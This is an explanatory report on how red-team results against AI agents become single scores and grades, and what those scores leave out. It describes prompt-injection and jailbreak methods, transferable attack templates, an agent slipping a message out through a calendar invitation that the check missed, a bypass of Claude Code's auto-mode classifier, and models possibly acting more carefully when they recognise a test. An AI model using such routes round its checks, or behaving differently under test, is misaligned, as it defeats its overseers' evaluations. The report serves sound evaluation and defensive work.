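# Single Scores for AI Agent Safety: What They Tell Decision Makers and What They Leave Out

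## How red-team results on an AI agent become one score

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can use tools to do things like read a mailbox, send email, edit files or move money. Its failures can therefore do more than produce bad text, as a chatbot's do, and may include a payment that has already gone out. For this reason, companies that build, buy or insure agents attack them in tests first, and a thorough test produces thousands of logged conversations. The executives who decide what happens to the agent mostly see a single score, which may be a percentage, an index from 0 to 100, a letter grade or a word such as "High". What they can learn from that score depends on how it was computed.

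Red teaming means attacking a system, or trying to provoke harmful behaviour from it, to find out where it fails. According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, red teamers traditionally looked for qualitative findings, such as a system's weaknesses and the attacks that exploit them, but now increasingly produce numbers. The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that count as successful.

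Prompt injection is a common attack on agents. The attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, to make the agent serve the attacker. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account. One reason injection through web pages and documents works well is that safety filters typically do not check outside content for instructions, according to *Scans*, a documentation page from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft (2025) has added tests for agents to its red-teaming product, covering prompt injection, prohibited actions, leaks of sensitive data and departures from the assigned task.

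Red-teaming can produce more transcripts than any board will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that drew about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced over 62,000 policy violations.

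A threat model is a description of who is attacking and what goals, access and resources they have. A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke company policy. Testers want to know whether an attack met that criterion, but have to rely on the judge's decision.

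### From the attack log to the decision

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* shows how a commercial product summarizes red-team results. An attacking language model sends the target questions about its purpose, generates attack goals that fit that purpose, and then tries to reach each goal through conversation. The log records these conversations in full. A judge marks each attack as a success or failure. If an attack runs over several turns, the judge gives a verdict only on the last turn, so several pages of conversation are reduced to one binary result.

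The next step is to calculate the rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number that drew a valid response. Attacks that end in an error are excluded. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, the manual of a similar tool, explains that if the target crashed or no evaluator could score the conversation, the result doesn't show whether the defences held. Its sample report covers six attacks. One ended in an error, three of the other five succeeded, and the top line shows FAIL with 60%.

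The product also computes a rate for each category of attack, and then a composite score, which is one number built from measurements of different things. For scans by an attacking model, Palo Alto Networks combines the number of goals reached with the number and complexity of the techniques needed to reach them. For scans from a fixed list of attacks, the number and severity of the successful attacks determine a score from 0 to 100, according to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*. Palo Alto Networks says the severities are "assessed subjectively by our in-house experts".

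Each range of scores, or band, then gets one label. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring*, the documentation of a tool for testing language-model applications, labels scores of 9.0 to 10.0 Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and anything lower Low. One of the worked examples on the same page labels a score of 5.65 High, although it falls in the Medium range.

At the top of the chain is a decision, and there are several kinds:

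- **Release.** Microsoft calls the attack success rate the key metric of its AI Red Teaming Agent and offers a scorecard to help teams decide whether a system is ready to deploy. Promptfoo suggests an automatic gate that blocks deployment above a system score of 7.0. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming* advertises exportable reports for "go/no-go decisions".
- **Purchase.** The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets vendors show a trustmark for agents in its public registry, on the strength of a certification with quarterly red teaming.
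- **Insurance.** ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, put them through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, received a certificate called AIUC-1, and obtained an insurance policy on the back of it.
- **Budget.** Promptfoo attaches repair deadlines to its bands, 24 to 48 hours for Critical and 30 to 90 days for Medium, so the label also settles where engineers spend their time.

Changing an individual verdict changes the overall score. Palo Alto Networks lets users overrule the judge and recompute every score, and its exports keep the original verdict, the correction, the user's identity and the time. Allowing corrections is sensible because judges make mistakes, but the record of those corrections protects only people who open the export.

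### The case for one figure

The most obvious argument for a single score is that it demands less of executives' attention. They have many risks to review, and an agent's test log is a small part of one of them. Palo Alto Networks introduced its executive reports in January 2026 for security and information chiefs who, according to the company's *AI Red Teaming*, need "high-level insights rather than granular technical details".

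Statisticians have argued over the same question about country rankings for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) credits composite scores with making complicated matters easier to interpret, allowing comparison over time, and promoting accountability. It also records the objection of the "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider the weights in any composite arbitrary.

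One reply to people who oppose aggregating results seems fairly strong for agents. A release decision is yes or no, so somebody has to combine the evidence at some point. Without a formula, an executive does it in their head, with weights that nobody wrote down. If the company publishes its rule, others can at least dispute the weights, and if it fixes a threshold before the test, it will find that threshold awkward to explain away afterwards. But this only helps if the rule ranks systems roughly as the executive would with all the facts, which depends on the rule chosen.

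### Aggregation rules

An aggregation rule combines many results into one score. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which lets strong results in one area offset weak results in another. The OECD handbook calls this property compensability. A plain mean still involves a choice of weights, because it gives every item the same weight. When all test cases are pooled into one rate, a category with twice as many cases counts twice as much.

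A weighted sum makes explicit how much each component counts toward the score. *AgentCanary* (2026), a test framework for agents, scores each task as α × outcome safety + β × security awareness + γ × usefulness, with the largest weight on outcome safety. Here too, an agent that does something unsafe can win back some points by being useful.

A score based on the maximum uses only the worst result. Promptfoo starts with its highest-scoring vulnerability, but also adds 0.5 for each additional critical vulnerability and 0.25 for each additional high-severity one. The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that rates models on four large-scale dangers, shows how much the choice between mean and maximum matters. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, put each test item to a model in several rewordings and in a simulated deployment.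 The dashboard's average view counts every response, while its worst-case view averages only the lowest-scoring response to each item. Switching from the average to the worst-case view lowered the scores of all 18 models by 14 to 37 points out of 100, on the same responses. However, a single wrong verdict can determine the maximum, which also ignores all less severe results.

A cap limits how much one component can contribute to the score. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simple risk score without a cap, which multiplies an agent's impact by its autonomy and then adds a weight for each tool, from 0.5 for a read-only internal query to 5.0 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. A search index with forty harmless query tools gets 20 points for them, while a payment agent with two wire-transfer tools gets 10, so the search index looks more dangerous. The paper replaces this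 sum with a bounded one. A cap can also apply to the total, so that a serious failure in one category limits the grade however good the other results are.

All these rules are unreliable when the inputs come from an ordinal scale, which puts outcomes in order but doesn't measure the distances between them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the worst thing an agent did from L0 (no harm) through L3 (an irreversible action that affects only the user) and L5 (giving another party standing access) to L6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions). Suppose one agent produces two L3 outcomes and another produces an L0 and an L5. The means are 3 and 2.5, so the first agent looks worse. But because the numbers only mark an order, L5 could just as well be numbered 10, which would raise the second agent's mean to 5 and make it look worse. Bands such as Medium and High are also ordinal,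 so their average has no fixed meaning until somebody decides how many Mediums equal a High.

### Two agents at 5 per cent

Two hypothetical agents each face 1,000 attacks, 250 in each of four categories, one of which is payments. About 5% of the attacks in each category succeed against Agent A, for a total of 50. The attacks that succeed against Agent B also total 50, but all of them are payment attacks, which is 20% of that category. Both agents have an overall attack success rate of 5%.

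Now suppose that a payment failure costs $100,000 and any other failure $1,000. A quarter of the attacks target payments, so the expected loss per attack is

A: 0.25 × 0.05 × $100,000 + 0.75 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $1,287.50

B: 0.25 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $5,000

B is nearly four times as costly. Here is how the two agents look under different summaries:

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 5% | 5% |
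| Highest category rate | 5% | 20% |
| Worst single outcome | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Category rates weighted by cost (100 to 1) | 5% | 19.4% |
| Safety score of Rabanser and colleagues (higher is safer) | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| Promptfoo score (higher is riskier) | 6.96 | 7.44 |

Taking the maximum of the category rates shows the difference between the agents, but taking the maximum of the individual outcomes does not, because each agent loses at least one payment. Weighting by cost gives the true ratio, but it requires dollar figures that companies rarely know this precisely.

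The last two rows apply published formulas to the example. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and they count a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high one as 1. If payment failures are high and the rest low, B comes out a little over twice as risky as A. The gap has shrunk because these weights make a payment failure four times as bad as another failure, where the dollars make it a hundred times as bad. (They designed the measure for ordinary faults and not for attacks, but the arithmetic carries over.)

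The Promptfoo row assumes that payment failures count as Critical, the others as Low, and that anyone could carry out the attacks. Most of the score then comes from fixed points for impact, and even an attack that rarely succeeds adds at least 1.5 points for exploitability. So a fourfold difference in expected loss becomes a difference of about half a point on a ten-point scale. The suggested gate happens to fall between the two scores, so A ships at 6.96 and B does not at 7.44. The formula ranks the agents correctly here, but an executive comparing the two scores would probably think the agents were very similar.

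The mean still correctly measures how often an attack works when attackers spread their efforts evenly over four categories. But the tester chose that even spread, and thieves may well prefer payments. If every attack targeted payments, B would lose $20,000 per attack and A would lose $5,000. B loses less than A only if fewer than about one attack in 300 targets payments.

### What a score can leave out

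An attack success rate alone doesn't show how severe the successful attacks were. The formula in Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* counts every finding as one success, whether its severity is critical, high, medium or low. The developer cdot65 documents an unofficial reporting tool for Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, with a sample report that shows a score of 2.76 and a success rate of 3.2% and, further down, lists six critical attacks that succeeded.

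Real defences can also lower the measured attack success rate without preventing serious harm. Owiredu-Ashley tested a filter that removed dangerous tools, including email, from an agent's menu. The measured rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 filtered runs, the agent delivered the message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked for an email, so the run was scored as a successful defence. A second defence, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions, lowered the rate from 48% to 40%, while the number of outcomes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. These counts are tiny and come from one model. The second result could easily be chance, but the calendar case is enough to show that the benchmark can miss a successful attack.

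Even a summary that includes severity can hide tail risk, the risk from rare outcomes whose harm is very large. The $100,000 loss per payment failure above could be the typical loss, or it could be the average of 999 failures that cost nothing and one that costs $100 million. B's expected loss is $5,000 per attack either way, but in the second case a single failure could threaten a company's survival. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average for this reason, and treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

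A score reflects only the attacks that testers tried, in the conditions they tested. Microsoft warns that its runs use synthetic data and mock tools, which do not represent real use. The total usually doesn't show which categories went untested, so a reader may assume the agent did well in them.

The single score also leaves out uncertainty. With 250 payment attacks, B's 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 15 to 25%, and A's 5% with roughly 3 to 9%, so the test does separate them. With only 20 payment attacks, four successes against B and one against A would give the same percentages, but the ranges would be about 6 to 44% and 0 to 25%, and nobody could say with much confidence which agent was safer. Repeated attempts and errors by the judge add further uncertainty.

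A score also applies only to one configuration on one date, because a different system prompt, an extra tool or a new model version makes a different agent. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, because the standard does not define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to submit. It also suggests asking for the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

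Readers seem to understand what a score means more readily than what it omits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but the designers had aimed to make the score's limits visible.

Of the details a single score leaves out, the tester's identity is perhaps the easiest to add, and it can matter a good deal. The company behind AIUC-1 writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser reports the founders' answer that they have reason to test hard because losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business. That is plausible, but the incentive depends on how much of the loss the company bears and whether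 claims arrive soon enough to weigh against the income from certifying.

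## The attack success rate as a summary of many attacks

Even a tester with no stake in the result has to decide what an attack success rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the difficulty. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, and anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better is using them to estimate survival among future patients. Similarly, a tester calculates an attack success rate from past attacks, but an executive wants to know how often future attacks will succeed.

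The attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker achieves a goal under a particular threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues include the true criterion of success in the threat model. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. Changing the threat model or the rule changes the probability being estimated, though testers will probably still call it the attack success rate.

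On this account, two such rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year survival on one treatment and three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately. This requires a fair sample of goals and a judge whose verdicts match the true criterion. Running more attacks would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't fix a failure of either condition.

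### One attempt or 392

Their main example concerns two methods of jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues had tested both on Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one called GCG. GCG spends 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to the request. The testers then generated one response per request and had the judge rule on it.

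The newer method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The testers sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and only that one went to the judge. The comparison is not conceptually coherent because 0.89 estimates how often the top-scored of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

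The number of tries matters a great deal because small probabilities accumulate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a request works on p = 1% of attempts and is tried k = 392 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^392, or about 2%. The request therefore counts as a success about 98% of the time.

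Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment to see how much of the 0.89 came from the extra tries. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and a slight chance on each try adds up to a substantial chance over 49 tries.

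They also took 160 requests from another study, which had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, and gave each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times without any jailbreak. With the model's sampling set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone seems to account for most of that method's success rate.

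The rate for many attempts can still be the right one to report. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* points out that a phishing campaign hits millions of people once each, while a state-backed attacker may run thousands of variations against one target. A company worried about phishing wants the rate for a single attempt, while one worried about state-backed attackers wants the rate for many.

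### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers publish rates at several attempt counts, and these contain information that a single rate doesn't. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it was the most resistant model on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Here are those figures beside the predictions of two simple models:

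| Attempts | Reported | If every target is equally vulnerable | If 37% of targets never fall and the rest fall 7.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

If every target had the same 4.7% chance of being broken on each attempt, a hundred attempts would break nearly all of them. The actual share is far lower, so some targets must be easier to break than others. The vulnerable ones are broken early, and later attempts on them add nothing to the count, while others resist repeated attempts. The last column shows that even a crude split of the targets into two groups closely reproduces the reported figures.

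That fit doesn't prove that 37% of the targets are safe. If one in 10,000 attempts on them succeeded on average, the figures up to a hundred attempts would look almost the same, but nearly two-thirds of those targets would fall within 10,000 attempts. Similar attacks tend to fail together, which would also flatten the curve. The formula also assumes that attempts don't improve, but a real attacker can learn from each failure.

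A single-attempt rate of 4.7% can come from a small weakness everywhere or a larger weakness in some places, and the rate alone does not show which. The difference matters for a release decision because engineers can look for localized weaknesses and fix them, or keep the agent away from those tasks.

VentureBeat also mislabels the three rates as results for coding. Later in the same article, it gives 4.7% as the score on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, lists that benchmark under tool use and covers coding in a separate section. A buyer who approved a coding agent because of the 4.7% would have relied on a test of tool use.

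Other tests of Opus 4.5 produced very different rates. In the 2026 competition with 464 participants that He and Zharmagambetov helped to report, it was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* describes a browser test in which an adaptive attacker got 100 attempts in each environment and about 1% of attacks succeeded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. The 1% and the 63% both involve 100 attempts, but the browser figure is a percentage of attacks and the benchmark figure is a percentage of targets. A 1% success rate with 100 attacks per environment could mean that one attack succeeded in every environment, or that every attack succeeded in one environment out of a hundred and none succeeded in the rest.

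More recent models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the July 2026 system card, that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The news aggregator TechFeed gives single-attempt rates of 0.2% and 0.5%, and reports that these come from a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic had dropped the old benchmark because its models scored almost perfectly on it. The 2.0% can therefore be fairly compared with the 5.5% for Opus 4.8 but not with the earlier 63%, since both the attacks and the number of attempts changed.

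Comparing companies is even harder. In June 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, Anthropic was publishing injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, most of them at several attempt counts. OpenAI published one score, for known attacks on connectors (links to outside services), and Google published none. Comparing Anthropic's rates with OpenAI's risks repeating the mistake of comparing 0.89 with 0.31.

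### Errors by the judge

Attack success rates that estimate comparable probabilities can still measure them badly, sometimes because the requests used in the test are poorly chosen. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests mentioned above was a question about how paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Chu and colleagues, who compiled the requests, reported success rates above 0.80 for the political ones on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. The high success rates therefore mostly reflected answers that the policy may have allowed.

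More often the problem is the judge. Let α be the true probability of success. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected attack success rate is then

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems with the same true rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. One system gets an expected score of 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. A vendor who states only that the judge is "80% accurate" therefore hasn't ruled out a gap this large between scores.

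Differences like this occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova and colleagues cite, noticed that both of their judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance, but rarely did so with other models.

At the low rates now common for agents, false positives matter even more. If an agent has a true attack success rate of 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and mislabels 2% of failed attacks as successes, the expected score is 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the recorded successes are then false alarms. If engineers halve the true rate to 0.5%, the score falls only to about 2.4%, so an executive relying on it would underestimate the improvement.

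In principle, testers can correct for this by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But they need to know the judge's error rates on that agent, which requires people to check a sample of its verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these error rates separately for each target, and note that jailbreaking studies rarely do. Agents have an advantage over chatbots here, because the judge can often check whether the payment went out or the file disappeared. This should reduce false positives, although such a check did not catch the calendar invitation in Owiredu-Ashley's test.

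In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the attack success rate depends on the choice of judge. They used Garak, a popular open-source scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model, to collect about 23,000 responses from three models. Then they had both Garak's own detectors, which mostly follow fixed rules such as searching for certain phrases, and a language model judge the same responses.

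In 22 of the 25 attack categories, the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses, and in six categories they disagreed on more than half. In the worst category they disagreed on 97%, so if one judge rated a model almost perfectly safe, the other would rate it almost completely unsafe. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the attack success rate unchanged, but nobody can count on that.

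Erez and colleagues had another language model check both judges' verdicts in those 22 categories. By that model's assessment, the scanner's detectors were right 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%. The detectors still did better in four categories, and replacing only some of them gave the best results. Replacing all of them added only about $5 to the cost of a scan, so cost is a weak reason to keep a poor judge.

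The reference model can also be wrong. It agreed with a human, the paper's first author, on 93% of a sample of 200 responses. The paper also states that scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction. This figure is an upper limit, because it is the largest share of responses in any category on which the judge and the reference model disagreed, and the score would move that far only if all the disagreements were in the same direction.

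### The agent red-teaming competition

Many of these problems are smaller when all the agents face the same test. Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran such a test from March 8 to April 6, 2025. This was the contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, with 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 violations. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and experts from the institute handled appeals.

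Gray Swan (2025) divided each model's successful attacks by the number of conversations people had with it. The rates ran from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than four times as high. But attackers got every model to commit every forbidden behaviour in the test, so if the score is instead the share of behaviours that attackers elicited at least once, all 22 models score 100%.

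The five most successful participants had 924 "unique breaks" each. If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, as seems likely, each of them succeeded on 924 of a possible 968 combinations. A rate of 1.47% is somewhat reassuring for a company that expects only casual attackers, but one that expects people like these five should assume that they will succeed.

The percentages also depend on when participants could attack each model and how often they did. OpenAI's o3 was added late and had only about 14,000 conversations, while most models had more than 60,000. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the late start may have inflated o3's rate, presumably because participants already knew which attacks worked. Gray Swan itself calls the overall rate an incomplete, high-level metric.

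An overall attack success rate doesn't show how success varies with the route of attack. Attacks through the chat window succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, while instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time. For prohibited actions, such as misusing a tool, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. An agent that reads incoming email is exposed to attacks through hidden instructions every day.

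The paper's average over both routes is 12.7%, which is higher than any single model's rate on Gray Swan's list. It is also nearly four times the 3.4% found by dividing the 62,000 successful attacks by the 1.8 million attempts. The two averages must weight the attempts differently, perhaps because the paper counts each scenario equally regardless of how many people attacked it. A reader who saw only one of these figures would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

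### Attacks that transfer

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. One attack per behaviour succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One reusable template succeeded on 58% of the behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

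An attack that works against one model may fail against others. In the contest, He, Zharmagambetov and their co-authors found strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios, but they also collected 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and failed against every closed model.

Suppose an insurer covers a hundred agents, each with a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the insurer can expect about five claims a year, and more than twelve would be very unusual. If the agents all run on related models, one new attack could breach most of them in the same week. The average might still be five claims a year, but most years would have few claims and an occasional year would have a very large number. The individual attack success rates would look the same in both cases.

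Replaying old attacks takes little effort and gives every model the same test, but it only measures whether attacks made for other models transfer to the one being tested. Someone who tunes an attack to a specific model will usually succeed more often.

### What zero successes means

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, an automated classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to confirm each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes the results of a prompt-injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, an attack success rate of 0.00%, and the result was the same for the two other Claude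 models in the test.

The two decimal places suggest more precision than 720 attempts can give. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, all 720 fail with probability (1 − p)^720. This equals 5% when p is about 0.4%. A true rate above 0.4% would therefore have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests, and statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.)

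However, the runs are probably not independent. An attack that fails in one scenario will tend to fail again when repeated against the same model. In the extreme case, the nine repetitions add no information, so the test has only 72 independent results and the upper bound rises to about 4%. The right bound lies between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the outcome varies between runs. By the same reasoning, Opus 5's score of 0% in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

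Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the test faced attacks developed for a different model. Related models tend to share weaknesses, so the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat favours OpenAI. Even so, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's own programming agent. Nobody in this test tuned an attack to Opus 5 itself, as a determined attacker would. The bounds also don't account for the possibility that a model behaves more carefully because it recognises a test.

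The test also gives little evidence about auto mode. When the testers switched it off, the average rate for the Claude models was 0.09%, which matches two successes in 2,160 runs. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, and most of the resistance seems to have come from the models themselves.

Other figures on the same page better show how the classifier performs on its own. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it. In another study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers slipped into permission prompts, while the 1,053 people who saw those prompts caught 13.6%. So the share of threats that got through was 0%, 7% or 11%, depending on the test. Anthropic warns readers not to take the 7%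 as the miss rate in ordinary use, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A much longer run of failed attacks would lower the upper bound on the attack success rate, but it would still support only the same kind of claim. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) discusses an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.05%. Willison accepts that models have become much harder to fool, but he still wouldn't deploy an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. His reason is that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker won't find something new.

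Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later succeeded against Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode in three or four out of every five runs, though he called his samples small. The 0.00% attack success rate is still correct for the 72 scenarios tested, which presumably did not include his attack.

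## Safety grades for AI systems from AILuminate and RiskRubric

Readers of an attack success rate have to decide for themselves what counts as low, and someone who buys software for a hospital may not know whether 5% is normal. Two public schemes make that judgement and give buyers a grade, much as rating agencies do for bonds. AILuminate, from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent. RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, began by grading AI models from A to F and is now expanding to agents.

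### How AILuminate grades a chat system

AILuminate covers 12 categories of harmful response, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Five are physical hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Five are non-physical, including hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. The other two, sexual content and unqualified specialist advice, depend on the context.

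The official test consists of 1,000 prompts per category, or 12,000 per language. MLCommons keeps them hidden so that developers can't tune their systems to them, and publishes another 12,000 for practice. A group of language models together checks whether each response breaks the benchmark's written standard. The share of responses that break it determines an overall grade and a grade for each category.

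Most of the grades are relative. MLCommons took the two safest open models it tested with fewer than 15 billion parameters and combined their results into a "reference system". The scale is:

- **Excellent:** fewer than 0.1% of responses are violations
- **Very Good:** less than 0.5 times as many violations as the reference system
- **Good:** between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many
- **Fair:** more than 1.5 times as many
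- **Poor:** more than 3 times as many

Grading a system against a reference system that answers the same prompts makes its violation rate easier to interpret. Experts wrote the prompts, and nobody knows how often real users make such requests, so a violation rate of 2% could come from an unsafe system or a hard test. Harder prompts should raise both systems' rates, so the ratio between them should change less than either rate.

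The drawback is that a system's grade can change when the system doesn't. Suppose a system gives violating responses to 1.6% of the prompts, or 192 out of 12,000. Its grade depends on the reference:

| Reference system's violation rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 2% | 0.8 | Good |
| 1% | 1.6 | Fair |
| 0.5% | 3.2 | Poor |

A buyer therefore can't tell from the grades whether a product that fell from Good to Fair between two versions of the benchmark got worse or small open models got better. MLCommons ties every official score to a benchmark version, so readers can at least avoid comparing grades across versions.

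The bands are also wide. Against a 2% reference rate, Good covers violation rates from 1% to 3%, so one Good system can produce three times as many violations as another. Chance can also decide the grade near a boundary. Against a 1% reference rate, Fair starts at 1.5%, so a system with 192 violations in 12,000 responses (1.6%) is graded Fair. But that result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1.4% to 1.8%, so the system's true rate could be in the Good band.

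An overall grade can hide a weak category, just as an overall attack success rate can. If every prompt counts equally, the system in the example could fail on 0.5% of prompts in eleven categories and 13.7% in the twelfth, and still get a Good against a 2% reference. The category grades would probably show the problem, but a buyer has to open the detailed report to see them.

MLCommons describes its Good grade as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one, given the current state of the art. Both descriptions can be true, but most people take "good" to mean more than "minimum acceptable".

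### What the grade covers and how vendors may advertise it

AILuminate tests single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. It evaluates only the content of the reply and assumes a naive or moderately knowledgeable user. It doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that refused every request could get the top grade, although MLCommons thinks such systems are rare.

MLCommons acknowledges on its results page that the tests "only have negative predictive power". A good result means that the tests found no critical weakness, but the system may still be unsafe. On that reading, a Poor grade is a better reason to reject a product than a Very Good grade is to approve one.

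The results page also lists models that met the criteria for inclusion but have no grade, because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. These include models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. A buyer shouldn't assume that an ungraded model would have done about as well as the graded ones.

Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, vendors may publish only official grades, and must state the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the system tested and the date they retrieved the result. They may not compare a grade with results from other benchmarks, or with AILuminate results from another version or language. They may combine several AILuminate results into a composite if they explain the method, but MLCommons doesn't endorse the composite.

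These rules prevent some of the mistakes people make with attack success rates, such as comparing figures from different tests. They don't require a vendor to give the violation rate or explain that the grade is relative. For someone buying an agent, the most useful part of the required wording is probably the benchmark's full name, because it contains the words "chat model".

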